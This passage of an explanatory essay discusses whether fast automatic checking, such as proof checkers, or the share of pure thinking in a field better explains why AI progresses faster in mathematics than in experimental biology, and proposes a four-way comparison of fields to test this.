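Fast checking lets an AI system try a thousand approaches to a problem and discard the ones that fail, without a person having to check them. It also lets developers train the model by rewarding it whenever it produces a valid proof. Ginkgo's cloud laboratory took six months to test about 36,000 mixtures for making protein. A proof checker that needed one second per attempt could check 36,000 attempts in ten hours. Developers training a model to propose drugs for lung fibrosis would have to wait a year or more for each result.

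The two explanations overlap, because an experiment is how a biologist checks an idea, and checking is one of the tasks in Jones's model. But they lead to different predictions about fields that consist of thinking and have no automatic checker, such as philosophy and much of theoretical physics. These fields should speed up about as much as mathematics if the share of thinking matters more, and lag behind it if checking does.

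There is little evidence on this so far. Chandrasekaran's AI-assisted paper on quantum gravity got a mixed reception, whereas nobody has to argue about a proof a computer has checked. That slightly favours the explanation based on checking, but it is only one paper on one of the hardest problems in physics.

OpenAI's mathematical results point slightly the other way. Hindustan Times reports that only 127 of the 372 solved problems came with code that guarantees the logic. Many of the papers are more than 100 pages long, and mathematicians may need years to work through them all. So the model could solve many problems without a computer checking the final proof, though it may have learned to reason from easier problems whose answers a computer could check.

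A better test would group fields by whether they need physical experiments and by whether their results can be checked quickly, then compare the four groups. Some physical experiments give quick answers, as in the robot laboratory that mixed dyes in five-minute rounds. If AI improves fastest at physical tasks like that one, and slowly at philosophy, which needs no physical experiments but is slow to check, then quick feedback matters more than whether a field needs physical experiments.

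If AI systems learn to reason well about cells only by having their predictions checked, biologists will need experiments to train the AI as well as to test its ideas. A company that wanted a better AI biologist might then get further by running a million quick, varied experiments on cells than by buying more computers. But if skill learned from proofs carries over to biology, AI could become much better at choosing experiments before anyone builds laboratories to train it, and the slow experiments that remained would mostly be the final tests in patients.
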